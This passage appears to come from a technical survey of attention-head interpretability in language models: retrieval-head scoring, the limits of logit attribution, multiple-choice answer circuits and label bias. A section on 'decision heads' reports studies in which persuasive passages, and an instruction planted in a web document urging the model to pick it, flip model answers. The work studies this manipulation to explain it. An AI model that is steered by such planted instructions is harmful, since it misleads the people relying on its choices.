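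Gema and colleagues work out one special case in which attention is a good guide to whether a head supports the answer. In this case, the head copies whatever token it reads, the output directions of different tokens are nearly perpendicular, and almost all the attention is on one position. The head then supports the answer only when it reads the answer, so checking which token it attends to most gives the same result as the projection. Earlier methods for finding "retrieval heads", which fetch information from long texts, relied on this check. It works when the answer can be copied word for word, but when the answer must be inferred, the best head's score on the check drops from 0.97 to 0.03.

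### Logit-Contribution Scoring

To find heads that fetch an answer without copying it, Gema and colleagues used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides one relevant statement, the "needle", in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The question shares little or no wording with the needle. Let $\phi_j$ be the contribution of position $j$ to the logit of the correct token, $m$ the number of tokens in the needle and $N$ the number in the whole text. A head's score at one step is

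$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{m}{N-m} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the second sum down to the amount that ordinary text of the needle's length would contribute. The final score is the average over all steps where the model produces a correct answer token, counting only trials where it recovers more than half of the answer.

In their worked example, which again uses illustrative numbers, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 positions together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, and the score is the difference, about 4.5. Most of this head's support comes from outside the needle, but it scores highly because the needle contributes far more per token. A head that pushed towards the answer equally from every position would score zero, however much it raised the logit. Unlike $\phi(c)$,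 which measures a head's support for the answer, the score measures how much that support depends on the needle.

Gema and colleagues tested the ranking on six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They replaced the queries of the top-ranked heads with an average query. This makes the heads' attention nearly independent of the text but doesn't change what they would write from each position. They measured performance on 800 new trials with ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled.

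| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| Token matching on NoLiMa | 0.337 |
| Token matching on texts with a literal answer | 0.292 |
| Needle contrast using attention weights only | 0.148 |
| Logit-Contribution Scoring | 0.000 |

Disabling randomly chosen heads left the result between 0.358 and 0.402, no matter how many were disabled. Scores also fell to nearly zero in four of the other five models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

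The attention-only row comes from a control that keeps the contrast between needle and other text but replaces $\phi_j$ with $a_j$. On Qwen3-8B, this control achieves about half of the improvement over the best older method, so the contrast matters as well as the projection. The projection also clearly helped on Qwen3-32B, where the control left 0.346, and on Gemma-3-12B. The two methods were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1.

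The order reversed on Gemma-3-27B. Disabling the 20 heads chosen by the attention-only control reduced ROUGE-L to 0.118, while disabling the 20 chosen by Logit-Contribution Scoring left it at 0.369. Attention can therefore be the better guide to which heads matter in some models, even though it ignores what a head writes. A correction for how later layers transform the residual stream closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but it made the choice of the first few heads worse. Gema and colleagues do not explain the reversal.

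Another objection is circularity. If researchers select heads because they raise the answer's logit, disabling them will lower that logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything. To test this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 lowest-scoring heads, which they describe as also contributing strongly to the answer, but from text outside the needle. ROUGE-L stayed close to its starting value in all six models.

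This test is weaker than it looks, for two reasons. The formula also gives a negative score to a head that reads the needle and pushes against the answer, and disabling such a head should not hurt. The intervention changes only where a head reads, so a head that writes much the same thing from every position would keep most of its effect.

The objection fits the results on other tasks less well. With the top-ranked heads disabled, the models still recalled facts and did arithmetic at close to their normal accuracy, which we wouldn't expect if the heads supported correct answers of every kind. Accuracy did fall on tasks that require reading. For Qwen3-8B, it fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, whose questions combine facts from several paragraphs, and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong, which involves tracking objects through a story. Across both tasks and all six models, disabling the heads ranked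 highest by Logit-Contribution Scoring did the most damage in six of twelve cases. On MuSiQue, disabling heads found by literal token matching did more damage in the two Gemma-3 models and OLMo-3.1.

### When later layers change what a head wrote

A projection measures only the direct effect of a head's output on the logits. The total effect also includes how later components respond, and the two can differ greatly. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in a four-layer model. Head 0.2, in the first layer, writes a vector that stays in the residual stream until the third layer. There, six of the eight heads write in the opposite direction and together remove about 90% of it.

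To check that this was a response to head 0.2, the researchers hid its output from the values that the third-layer heads read. Afterwards, 91% of the vector remained in the stream, compared with 12% in a normal run. On average, the third-layer heads cancelled about 61% of head 0.2's apparent contribution to the logits. In such a case, the sum over all components is still correct because it includes the cancelling entries, but the entry for head 0.2 alone overstates its net effect.

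The researchers then built prompts that make that mistake easy. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and the projection of head 0.2 suggests that the head contributes to this preference. But when they fed the head 300 unrelated texts instead, its apparent support for "bottom" stayed the same, so that support could not have come from the sentence about the cupboard. The same replacement severely changed the contributions of the other heads with large projections. This evidence concerns one head in one small model. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and adding activation patching.

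The projection can also miss heads that matter. For example, the S-Inhibition heads influence what the name movers read, but the S-Inhibition heads' own projections don't show this. If a head's output supports the answer only after a feed-forward layer converts it, the head's projection doesn't include that support either.

These limits also affect recent models. Gema and colleagues ranked heads both by their own score and by activation patching, and the two top-ten lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, their score selected several heads in the first layer that patching did not. Later layers may cancel what these heads write, or other paths may compensate when only one head is changed, as in self-repair, but Gema and colleagues could not tell which. They conclude that their top 50 heads matter as a group, but that the list does not establish how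 important each head is.

### Holding the normalisation fixed

The scale of the final normalisation depends on the whole stream, so removing a head changes the scale applied to everything else, which the projection ignores. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small. For each head, they compared the projection with the exact change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output just before the final normalisation. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%. The error was zero in a version of the model they had fine-tuned to use fixed scales in place of the normalisation.

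A short calculation shows when this error matters. Let $D$ be the dot product of the final stream with the direction of interest, and $d$ the part of it that comes from the head. Let $\sigma$ be the scale with the head present and $\sigma'$ the scale without it. Then

$$\underbrace{\frac{D}{\sigma} - \frac{D-d}{\sigma'}}_{\text{exact effect}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{d}{\sigma}}_{\text{projection}} \;=\; (D-d)\left(\frac{1}{\sigma} - \frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

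The error is proportional to $D-d$, the contribution of all the other components. If removing a head shrinks the scale by 2%, a contribution of 30 from those components to one candidate's logit grows by about 0.6, while a contribution of 1 to the difference between two candidates' logits grows by only 0.02. Baroni and colleagues measured single logits, where the other components' contribution can be large. For two closely matched candidates, the projection of the logit difference should be considerably more accurate than the 49% figure suggests.

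### Output directions in middle layers

Researchers often project a head's output onto the whole vocabulary and treat the highest-scoring tokens as a description of what the head writes. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that this assumes vectors inside the model use the same directions as the output vocabulary, which may not be true within attention layers or in models whose representations rotate from layer to layer. They class the evidence from such projections as correlational. A head's direct effect doesn't depend on this assumption, because the residual stream carries the head's output to the end of the model, where the model applies those directions. The projection is misleading when a head in the middle of the model writes something for later components to use and the highest-scoring tokens have little to do with it.

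One response is to learn a separate translation for each head. In *Attention Lens*, Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023) trained a "lens" for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each lens is a matrix that turns the head's output into a score for every token. Together the lenses have about 5.5 billion parameters, far more than the model itself, and training them took roughly 14,000 GPU hours. The researchers judged the resulting token lists richer than those from the ordinary output directions, but had not yet tested the lenses quantitatively or causally. The lists are also hard to interpret because each lens learns to predict the model's final output from one head, so it may show tokens that merely tend to accompany what the head writes.

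For their correction on Gemma-3-27B, Gema and colleagues used the tuned lens, an earlier method that learns one translation for each layer. With it, the highest-scoring heads were still mainly in layers 35 to 60, but two heads in layer 11 appeared that the plain projection had missed. This suggests that using the output directions does not fully explain the concentration in late layers. Both kinds of lens are linear, so they cannot capture what the nonlinear feed-forward layers do.

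*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) uses the same output directions but combines examples differently. The method collects a head's outputs over many prompts and picks the one token direction that best accounts for all of them, then the direction that best accounts for what is left, and so on. In Mistral-7B (2023), this produced clear lists for some heads, such as months for one and nationalities for another.

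Basile and colleagues then selected the heads whose outputs were best explained by country names, and reversed the sign of those outputs. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, noticeably reduced accuracy on questions whose answer is a country and had a smaller effect on other questions. When they instead selected heads by their average projection onto country names, accuracy fell equally on both kinds of question. This method had found heads that mattered for answering questions, but not heads specific to countries.

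### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

All these methods treat the head as the unit that performs a function. Luger and colleagues built HeadVis to examine heads on ordinary text, because a head's behaviour on one narrow task often gives a misleading idea of what it does elsewhere. The tool shows the examples on which a head is most active and breaks down both its attention scores and its output into features.

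One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help the model measure the width of a line of text, by attending from one line break to the previous one. HeadVis showed that it has two other jobs. When the model splits a year such as 1776 into "1" and "776", the head attends from the second part to the first, and it also links the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". The queries, keys and outputs for the three jobs formed separate clusters. Unexpectedly, the head attended strongly for the years 1000 to 1986 but not for later ones.

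A projection on a particular prompt is still valid when the head has several jobs, but we can infer less from an average over many prompts. A head that seems unimportant over a large collection of text may be decisive in the few cases where one of its jobs applies. Unlike a single neuron, a head can write the result of each job in a different direction, so later components can distinguish them.

A head can also look narrower than it is. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head known for copying the chosen label in multiple-choice questions. The examples on which it was most active included sentiment classification and dialogue between two speakers, but no multiple-choice questions. In each case, the head read content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it. The researchers' best guess is that this is one general job, but they examined only a handful of examples and do not have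 a description precise enough to test.

Conversely, several heads may share one job, so that studying any single head doesn't reveal it. Researchers call this attention head superposition. A toy model with one layer and two heads shows how it could work. The model receives two numbers from 1 to 4 and must produce the token assigned to that pair, regardless of order. Each head attends only to the number that comes first in its fixed priority order, which is 2, 3, 4, 1 for head A and 1, 4, 3, 2 for head B.

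Suppose the numbers are 3 and 4. Head A attends to the 3, which it does only when there is no 2, so it supports the answers for 3 with 1, 3 or 4. Head B attends to the 4, which it does only when there is no 1, so it supports the answers for 4 with 2, 3 or 4. Both heads support only the answer for 3 and 4. If each head added 1 to the score of every answer it supports, the correct answer would gain 2 and its nearest rivals 1. Head A's projection alone would be the same for the correct answer and the answer for 3 and 1. Adding the heads' projections gives the right result, but ranking the heads by their individual projections would hide how the model reached it.

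This toy example does not show that sharing is necessary. A single head with at least four dimensions can solve the same task, so one can also describe the two heads as simply dividing the work. The case for superposition is stronger with one dimension per head, where the model still solved the task perfectly using two heads. Luger and colleagues suspect that some behaviours in real language models are spread over several heads, but know of no confirmed example. They also note that their analyses examine one pair of positions at a time, and so cannot detect rules of the form "attend to this if it is present, otherwise to that", which the toy model depends on.

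Several methods are meant to replace heads with better units by learning many simple components, each of which writes in a single direction. Such a component could isolate one of a head's several jobs, or collect a job that several heads share. But copying, though a single behaviour, involves writing in a different direction for each token, so these methods split it into many components. Luger and colleagues suggest testing the methods first on early heads whose jobs are already clear, such as the one that reads line breaks and years.

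## Which heads pick the option in multiple-choice questions

In the sentence about Mary and John, a head can copy the answer from the text. A multiple-choice question takes more steps, because the model must reply with a letter that means nothing by itself. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) uses the very easy question "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", with the letters A to D in front of yellow, grey, blue and pink. The model has to work out which option is right, find the letter that belongs to it (called symbol binding), and raise that letter's logit above the other three.

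The layout of the prompt makes it harder to bind each letter to its option. The letter comes before the option, and a position can only take in information from earlier positions, so the residual stream at "A" contains nothing about "yellow". The end of an option comes after both the letter and the text, so a model could carry the letter forward to that position and read it there. Or it could identify the right option first and then look back to find its letter.

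### Correct letter heads and content gatherers

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the heads that pick the option in Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. They used questions from MMLU, a large benchmark of exam-style questions. Smaller versions of Chinchilla failed to link answers to their letters even when they had some of the knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the right letter for 26% of the questions, which is about chance, but reached 32% when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead. The full model reached 68% by letter and 65% by text. On an artificial task where the models only had to find the option that matched a given word, the smaller ones spread their probability evenly over the four letters.

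Lieberum and colleagues looked for the components that output the letter by computing the value-output projection of every head and feed-forward layer on the four letters. They then subtracted the average of the four, so a component that raises all the letters equally scores zero. Just 45 components, 32 of them heads, supplied 80% of the total positive effect. When they copied the outputs of all 45 from a run on another question, the model mostly switched to that question's answer.

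The researchers sorted the heads into loose groups by where they attend from the last position. Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the correct option and copy it. Head 40.62, one of these, had the largest direct effect of any head. Uniform heads spread their attention over all the letters, while single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is correct. Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens and seem to strengthen existing information.

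Head 24.18 showed how the correct letter heads find their letter. Its own projection was small, but patching it had a large effect on the answer. Path patching traced this effect to the queries of the correct letter heads. Head 24.18 is one of three "content gatherers", which attend from the last position to the final tokens of the right option's text. Sometimes they divide their attention between the ends of several options, which may reflect uncertainty about the answer. The evidence suggests that Chinchilla goes back for the letter:

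1. Content gatherers in layers 19, 24 and 26 read the end of the right option and copy information about it to the last position.
2. The correct letter heads use this information in their queries, which then match the key of one letter.
3. The correct letter heads copy that letter to the output. Feed-forward layers have already strengthened the letter's identity at its own position, and they do this for all four letters regardless of which is right.

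Lieberum and colleagues did not verify every link, and they left open how the content gatherers find the right option. (*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that also read the option text and not the letters.)

A head could also find the letter by elimination. It could score each letter by the number of wrong options before it and exclude any letter after the right option. If C is right, A scores zero, B scores one and C scores two, while D is excluded, so the head picks C. This rule works even if a letter's position contains no information about the text that follows it. Lieberum and colleagues think head 30.45 may use some version of this rule.

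Some of their results are hard to reconcile. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. On questions where B was correct, patching almost any of the 45 components by itself lowered the correct letter's logit. The researchers suspected that self-repair distorts the results of patching single components, but had no firm explanation.

### Changing the labels

A correct letter head might select the third item in a list, or it might select the letter C. To find out, Lieberum and colleagues first split each query and key into its average over many prompts and a deviation from that average:

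$$q\cdot k = \bar q\cdot\bar k + \delta q\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot\delta k + \delta q\cdot\delta k$$

The first two terms are the same for all four letters, and only the last term identified the right one. If the right letter carried a general mark meaning "correct", the third term would also have been highest there, because an average query could detect the mark. The key therefore encodes which label it belongs to, and the query encodes which label to read.

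The deviations of the keys formed four tight clusters, arranged like the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries pointed towards the matching corner. Three dimensions were enough to reproduce the effect of the heads' attention. This makes sense because any four points fit in a three-dimensional space.

The researchers then changed the prompts. Using new separators between the options or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When they replaced A to D with random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's error on the right letter). With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did poorly at the task, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. An informal check suggested that the heads could still have copied the numbers but barely attended to them.

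List position and letter identity therefore both seem to matter. For the new labels, queries and keys pointed in roughly the usual directions, but their deviations from the average were smaller. Smaller deviations alone can make a choice less clear, because they bring the attention scores closer together.

### Selecting a letter and then amplifying it

Wiegreffe and colleagues studied three smaller models from 2024, Olmo 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They wrote several versions of each question, with the right option in different places. To find where the choice arises, they copied the stream at the last position, one layer at a time, from a version whose answer was B into the run of a version whose answer was A.

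In Olmo, copying the residual stream from before layer 24 did not change the answer, because later heads could still read the options in the original prompt and their output determined the answer. Copying the stream from after layer 24 switched the answer to B. Patching heads separately showed that a single head in layer 24 accounted for the effect.

At that point the letter is not yet prominent in the logits. Projecting the stream onto the output directions after each layer showed that the chosen letter rose most at layers 26 and 29. The heads in layers 26, 27 and 29 widened its lead over the other letters, while the feed-forward layers raised all four. Only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer noticeably affected any of the letters.

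In Olmo, the key layers were largely the same on three datasets of very different difficulty. The model scored 100% on the questions about colours, 62.4% on HellaSwag (choosing the best ending for a short description) and 53.5% on MMLU. The Llama and Qwen models showed a similar pattern at different layers.

When the options carried the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although the prompt did not use those labels. They then switched abruptly to the right set, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23. This did not happen when the options were numbered 1 to 4.

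Another test by Wiegreffe and colleagues helps explain the switch. They patched between lettered and numbered versions of a question, keeping the right option in the same position. This time layer 29 mattered most, not layer 24. They suggest that layer 24 encodes the option's position in the list and layer 29 encodes the label at that position. If so, a model could select the right option and still output the wrong label.

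### Lack of knowledge or failure of format

The question about corn belongs to a set that Wiegreffe and colleagues built to separate these two causes of error. Each prompt states the answer, so the model needs no outside knowledge. After three worked examples, every model tested could name the colour with 100% accuracy, so a model that picks the wrong letter is failing to handle the multiple-choice format. Many models were perfect or nearly perfect on this task but did far worse on MMLU and HellaSwag, so most of their errors on those benchmarks came from difficulty with the questions themselves.

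Training checkpoints of Olmo 7B show that it learned the format between 80,000 and 100,000 steps, when its accuracy on the colour task rose from near chance to near 100%. It was still poor at the harder datasets at that point. At first the correct letter's logit was only slightly higher than the others, and the gap grew with further training. On the harder datasets, the gap was smaller even in the fully trained model and even when it answered correctly. When the gap is small, a modest fixed preference for another letter is enough to change the answer.

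### Reading the answer from a single head

If a middle layer makes the choice, one might read it there and ignore the output. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, did this with a query-key score. For option $i$, it is the dot product of a head's query at the last token with its key at the line break after that option:

$$S_i = q_{\text{last}} \cdot k_{t_i}$$

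The option with the highest score is the head's answer. Many current models encode position by rotating queries and keys before comparing them, which makes the result depend on the distance between tokens. The query-key score uses the vectors before this rotation, so it can differ from the head's actual attention score.

Tulchinskii and colleagues tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each dataset, they chose the best head using 5% of the questions and tested it on other questions. They also added two options to each question that were never correct, "None of the above" and "I don't know". The best heads were in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1-8B, four of them (16.19, 17.26, 17.29 and 18.9) beat the model's own output on all four real datasets.

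Tulchinskii and colleagues call these select-and-copy heads. Like Chinchilla's content gatherers, they read the end of the right option. Taking the score from the option letters was almost useless when the prompt had no worked examples, but it worked well for some heads when the prompt had five. The researchers suggest that there may be several types of select-and-copy head.

To test whether the model uses these heads, researchers zeroed the outputs of all heads that scored above chance. Accuracy fell almost to chance. For comparison, they ran the same test on equal numbers of random heads. The result shows that the heads matter as a group, but not how much the model relies on any one of them. Zeroing outputs can also disrupt the model beyond removing the heads' contribution.

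The table compares percentages of correct answers for Llama 3.1-8B. PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, estimates how strongly a model favours each letter by rearranging the options in a small set of questions. It then corrects for this preference in the model's answers to other questions.

| Source of the answer | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 59.0 | 80.6 | 38.8 | 51.2 |
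| Output corrected with PriDe | 62.4 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Best head | 63.4 | 84.0 | 63.4 | 57.0 |
| Model's output after five worked examples | 63.7 | 86.1 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
| Best head after five worked examples | 62.0 | 85.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

(CosmosQA tests reading comprehension, and HaluDialogue asks for the best reply in a dialogue.)

### When the head is right and the output is wrong

Tulchinskii and colleagues conclude that the middle layers often contain the right answer and that later layers tend to override it. The table supports a narrower reading for this model. Suppose the logit of each letter is the sum of two parts,

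$$\ell_i = c_i + b_i$$

where $c_i$ depends on the content of the option and $b_i$ only on its letter. If the content favours C over A by 1.5, but the model prefers the letter A by 2, the output is A. A head that reflects only the content would choose C. Subtracting $b_i$ from the output would also give C, but only if the information in $c_i$ had reached the output.

On HellaSwag, the best head improves on the model's output by 24.6 points, and the letter correction alone improves it by 24.2. The later layers must therefore have kept most of the information about the right option, but a preference among the labels outweighed it. Five worked examples also remove most of the gap between the head and the output. On HaluDialogue, however, the head still leads the output by 5.7 points after five examples and the corrected output (62.3%) by 4.7, so letter preference doesn't explain the whole gap.

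The largest gap was on HaluDialogue in Llama 3.1-70B, where the best head scored 68.7% and the model's output scored 18.9%. The right answers were evenly spread over A to D, so always choosing one of these letters would have scored about 25%. The output's lower score suggests that the model often picked one of the two extra options, which were never correct.

The researchers also had information the model lacked, because they used questions with known answers to choose which of Llama 3.1-8B's 1,024 heads to trust. When they instead chose a group of heads using only an artificial word-matching task, accuracy on HellaSwag was 49.1%. That still beat the model's output, but by much less than the best head did, at 63.4%. In some larger models, the best head had no advantage. On MMLU, for example, Llama 3-70B's output scored 75.3% and its best head scored 74.5%.

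The results do not depend much on removing the position rotation from the query-key score. Without worked examples, the actual attention weights gave similar results: 62.7% on MMLU, 84.2% on CosmosQA, 59.5% on HellaSwag and 56.6% on HaluDialogue. The attention of these heads therefore follows the right option fairly closely.

Even when researchers can read an answer from a head, the rest of the model may not be able to use it as a choice. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this on arithmetic, comparisons and dates in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, disabling a group of heads damaged the model's arithmetic with clock times, and restoring the leading head's normal activity in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. But copying a head state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt did not make the model add.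 It raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.21, while a control copy from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.34.

None of the heads that Quirke fully tested transferred its operation cleanly, although the method did detect some known transferable states. The tested heads were not multiple-choice heads. But the main evidence for select-and-copy heads is that the answer can be read from them and that ablating them does damage, which Quirke found insufficient to establish a transferable choice. The patching results from Chinchilla and Olmo go further because the copied activity changed the model's answer.

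### How sharply heads attend to the labels

The choice of labels also affects models that take images as well as text. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven such models on 48 formats that differed only in their labels and punctuation. Even though they controlled for the order of the options, the ranking of the models often changed. Newer models were also affected. On one dataset, the accuracy of GPT-5.2-mini ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across formats.

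To look for a cause in attention, Rosenthal and colleagues picked out heads that consistently attended strongly to the labels. They measured the margin between the label with the most attention and the runner-up. On V\*Bench, a test of detail in high-resolution images, lowercase letters gave an average margin of 0.651 and an accuracy of 80.1%, while Roman numerals gave 0.499 and 74.3%. The correlation between margin and accuracy was 0.934 across five sets of labels, and 0.930 for the same heads on a second dataset with four sets.

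These correlations are each based on only four or five points, and the researchers did not change the attention to test whether accuracy would change too. A sharper margin may help the model copy the right label, or the sharper margin and higher accuracy may both result from a clearer choice earlier in the model. Familiarity with the labels does not fully explain the differences, since the names of Greek letters worked better than numbers.

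Some failures start before attention, in the tokenizer, which may split "(A)" into "(A" and ")" so that "A" is never its own token in the prompt. Four of the models lost accuracy when this happened, from 5 points in Phi-3.5 to 43 in LLaVA-1.5. We would expect such losses if a head must copy the bare letter, but Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-VL did not have them.

### Preferences for a letter or a place

*Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a preference for a label, such as the letter A, from a preference for a place in the list. In *PageRecall* (2026), a system answering 50 questions chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times, although the right answers were probably spread about evenly. D was also the last option, so either preference could explain the result. In a separate set of questions, asking each question again with the option texts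 moved and taking a majority vote corrected two answers. This method can reduce both kinds of bias, but separating them would require putting the letter D somewhere other than last.

Position preferences also appear when models write questions. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) found that models such as Qwen3-30B and Gemini-2.5-Flash put the right answer in some positions more often than others. Versions trained for reasoning generally had a smaller bias, but larger models did not reliably do better.

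Several of the heads described above could produce such preferences. Chinchilla's single letter heads attend to the same letter whichever option is right. One such head can't choose correctly alone, but Lieberum and colleagues note that several together might. Most of the 13 feed-forward layers they identified also favoured one or two letters. Wiegreffe and colleagues found heads in Olmo that supported particular letters. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, they found an early preference for A that appeared at layer 20 and had largely gone by layer 22.

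Tulchinskii and colleagues added two options that are never correct to the end of their questions, which helps identify heads that favour a position. With four options, a head whose query-key score is always highest for the last one is right 25% of the time, the same as a head that guesses at random. With the two extra options, the accuracy of the head that favours the last option falls almost to zero, while that of the random head falls to about 17%. The researchers found heads of both kinds. Even good select-and-copy heads sometimes favoured particular options.

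These observations identify possible causes, but they don't show that any of the heads causes the model's overall preference. A direct test would be to disable the suspected heads and check whether the model's choices become more even.

The interventions that have reduced these biases acted on other parts of a model. Li and Gao (2024), cited by Wiegreffe and colleagues, traced GPT-2's preference for A to its feed-forward layers and greatly reduced it by changing a single vector there. *One Bias After Another* (2026) studied reward models, which score the answers of other models, and removed the directions that encode the position of the selected answer. In a model based on DeBERTa, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 percentage points on mathematics questions. In a small Qwen-based model, it fell only from 17.2 to 16.0. Both heads and feed-forward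 layers can write along such directions, so even the DeBERTa result doesn't show which of them caused the bias.

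## What marks one option to be read

Chinchilla's content gatherers and the select-and-copy heads of smaller models read the end of the right option. A head's matrices are the same for every prompt, so whatever makes it attend to that option rather than the others must be in the vectors it receives. Earlier layers may have marked the right option, so that its key scores highest whatever the query contains. Or the options may carry only their content, while the query at the last position describes what to look for.

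### Heads that carry a change of answer

Changing the model's choice while keeping the question and options the same helps to find what causes that choice. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) does this with persuasive text in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-3 12B, OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each persuasive prompt contains a passage that argues for one wrong option by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. The matching clean prompt has a neutral sentence instead. The question always comes before the options. Among questions a model answered correctly with the clean prompt, the persuasive prompt led to a wrong answer in 34% of cases for Gemma-3, 47% for Llama-3, 54% for Qwen3 and 63% for OLMo-2.

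In a second task, the models chose the best of four web documents for a search query. The persuasive version added an instruction to one document, urging the model to select it.

Sun and colleagues then patched the output of one component at a time from the clean run into the persuasive one. In Llama-3, restoring head 17.24 raised the probability of the correct option by 47.28 percentage points on average. The next most effective of the model's 1,024 heads raised it by 12.00 points. One head also stood out in Gemma-3 (65.72 points) and in OLMo-2 (36.42 points). In Qwen3, two heads in layer 24 raised the probability by 36.10 and 28.36 points when restored separately, and by almost 80 points when restored together. Feed-forward layers had much less effect. The researchers call these heads decision heads.

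These averages describe only clear switches. The patching experiments included a pair of prompts only if the chosen option led every other by at least 10 points in both versions. This left 277 pairs for Llama-3. Other heads could be involved when persuasion changes the answer between nearly tied options.

The decision heads respond to evidence as well as persuasion. The researchers also used pairs of prompts in which a short context leaves a question open and a longer one settles it, so the answer should change. They copied each head's output from the longer version into the shorter one. Head 17.24 again had the largest effect in Llama-3, and copying it alone switched the answer to the supported option in 44.6% of 500 pairs. Gemma-3's decision head also ranked first in its model, with 47.4%. Qwen3's best head switched only 6.0%, although it cut the model's preference for "cannot be determined"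 from 22.8 logits to 11.5. So the heads seem to help choose options in general, and persuasive text works through them.

### Copying whichever option is read

The outputs of head 17.24 form four clusters, one for each option, at the corners of a tetrahedron. Three dimensions contain 84.54% of their variance, and a fourth would add only 1.88%. When persuasion succeeded, the output jumped from the correct option's corner to the corner of the option that the passage argued for. When persuasion failed, it stayed where it was. Restoring only the part of the clean output that lies in these three dimensions raised the correct option's probability by 50.41 points, and restoring everything else changed it by −0.36. (The options always carried the letters A to D in order, so a corner could stand for the letter or for the place in the list.)

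Sun and colleagues tested whether the head works out the answer or passes on the identity of whichever option it reads. They averaged the vectors at each option's tokens and put the averages through the head's value-output circuit. In Llama-3, each result pointed in almost the same direction as the head's real output for that option (cosine similarity above 0.99) and matched the other options' outputs far less well. The match was less clear in some other models, but the corresponding option always matched best. The vectors at the option tokens already form four clusters along the directions that the circuit reads, so the head has little to compute.

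If the heads only copy, persuasion should work mainly by changing where they attend. The researchers tested this with attention-pattern-only patching, which gives each decision head its attention weights from the clean run but keeps the value vectors from the persuasive run. The table compares the resulting gain in the correct option's probability, in percentage points, with the gain from restoring the whole output.

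| Decision head | Whole output | Attention pattern only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 17.24 | 47.28 | 42.10 |
| Gemma-3, 29.11 | 65.72 | 56.87 |
| OLMo-2, 18.19 | 36.42 | 27.05 |
| Qwen3, 24.31 | 36.10 | 28.16 |
| Qwen3, 24.29 | 28.36 | 19.93 |

The attention pattern alone produces 89% of the full effect in Llama-3 and at least 70% in every head. The remainder suggests that persuasion also changes what the heads read from the options, and that it does so more in OLMo-2 and Qwen3 than in Llama-3.

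The clean pattern helped mainly by changing how the head divided its attention among the options, rather than by moving attention from the persuasive passage to the list. A further experiment kept the total attention on the list at its value with the persuasive passage present, and restored only how the head divided that total among the options. In Llama-3, this gained 51.16 points, compared with 55.42 for restoring the whole output.

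The passages in that experiment described the wrong option without naming it, which also tests whether the heads simply match a repeated name. Removing the name made the passages less persuasive, lowering Llama-3's rate of wrong answers from 47% to 34% and Qwen3's from 54% to 27%. But the same heads still had the largest effects.

### One number for each option

An attention score compares a query with a key along many directions at once. Sun and colleagues asked whether one direction on each side would be enough. They searched for a query direction $u_q$ and a key direction $u_k$ that together best reproduce the head's attention scores at all positions, without using the answers to the questions. With $\Omega = W_Q^\top W_K$ as before, this rank-one approximation is

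$$s_j \approx \underbrace{\frac{(u_q\cdot x_{\text{last}})\,(u_q^\top \Omega\, u_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}}_{\beta}\;\underbrace{(u_k\cdot x_j)}_{m_j}$$

The factor $\beta$ depends on the last position and is the same for every option. The factor $m_j$, called the option-routing feature, depends only on the option. It is a single number that measures how strongly the option attracts the head's attention. When $\beta$ is positive, as it was on every prompt tested, the option with the highest $m_j$ gets the most attention, and $\beta$ only sets how concentrated the attention is on that option.

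The table shows the effect with invented numbers, ignoring all positions outside the options.

| Feature on A, B, C and D | $\beta$ | Weights of A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.55, 0.20, 0.12, 0.12 |
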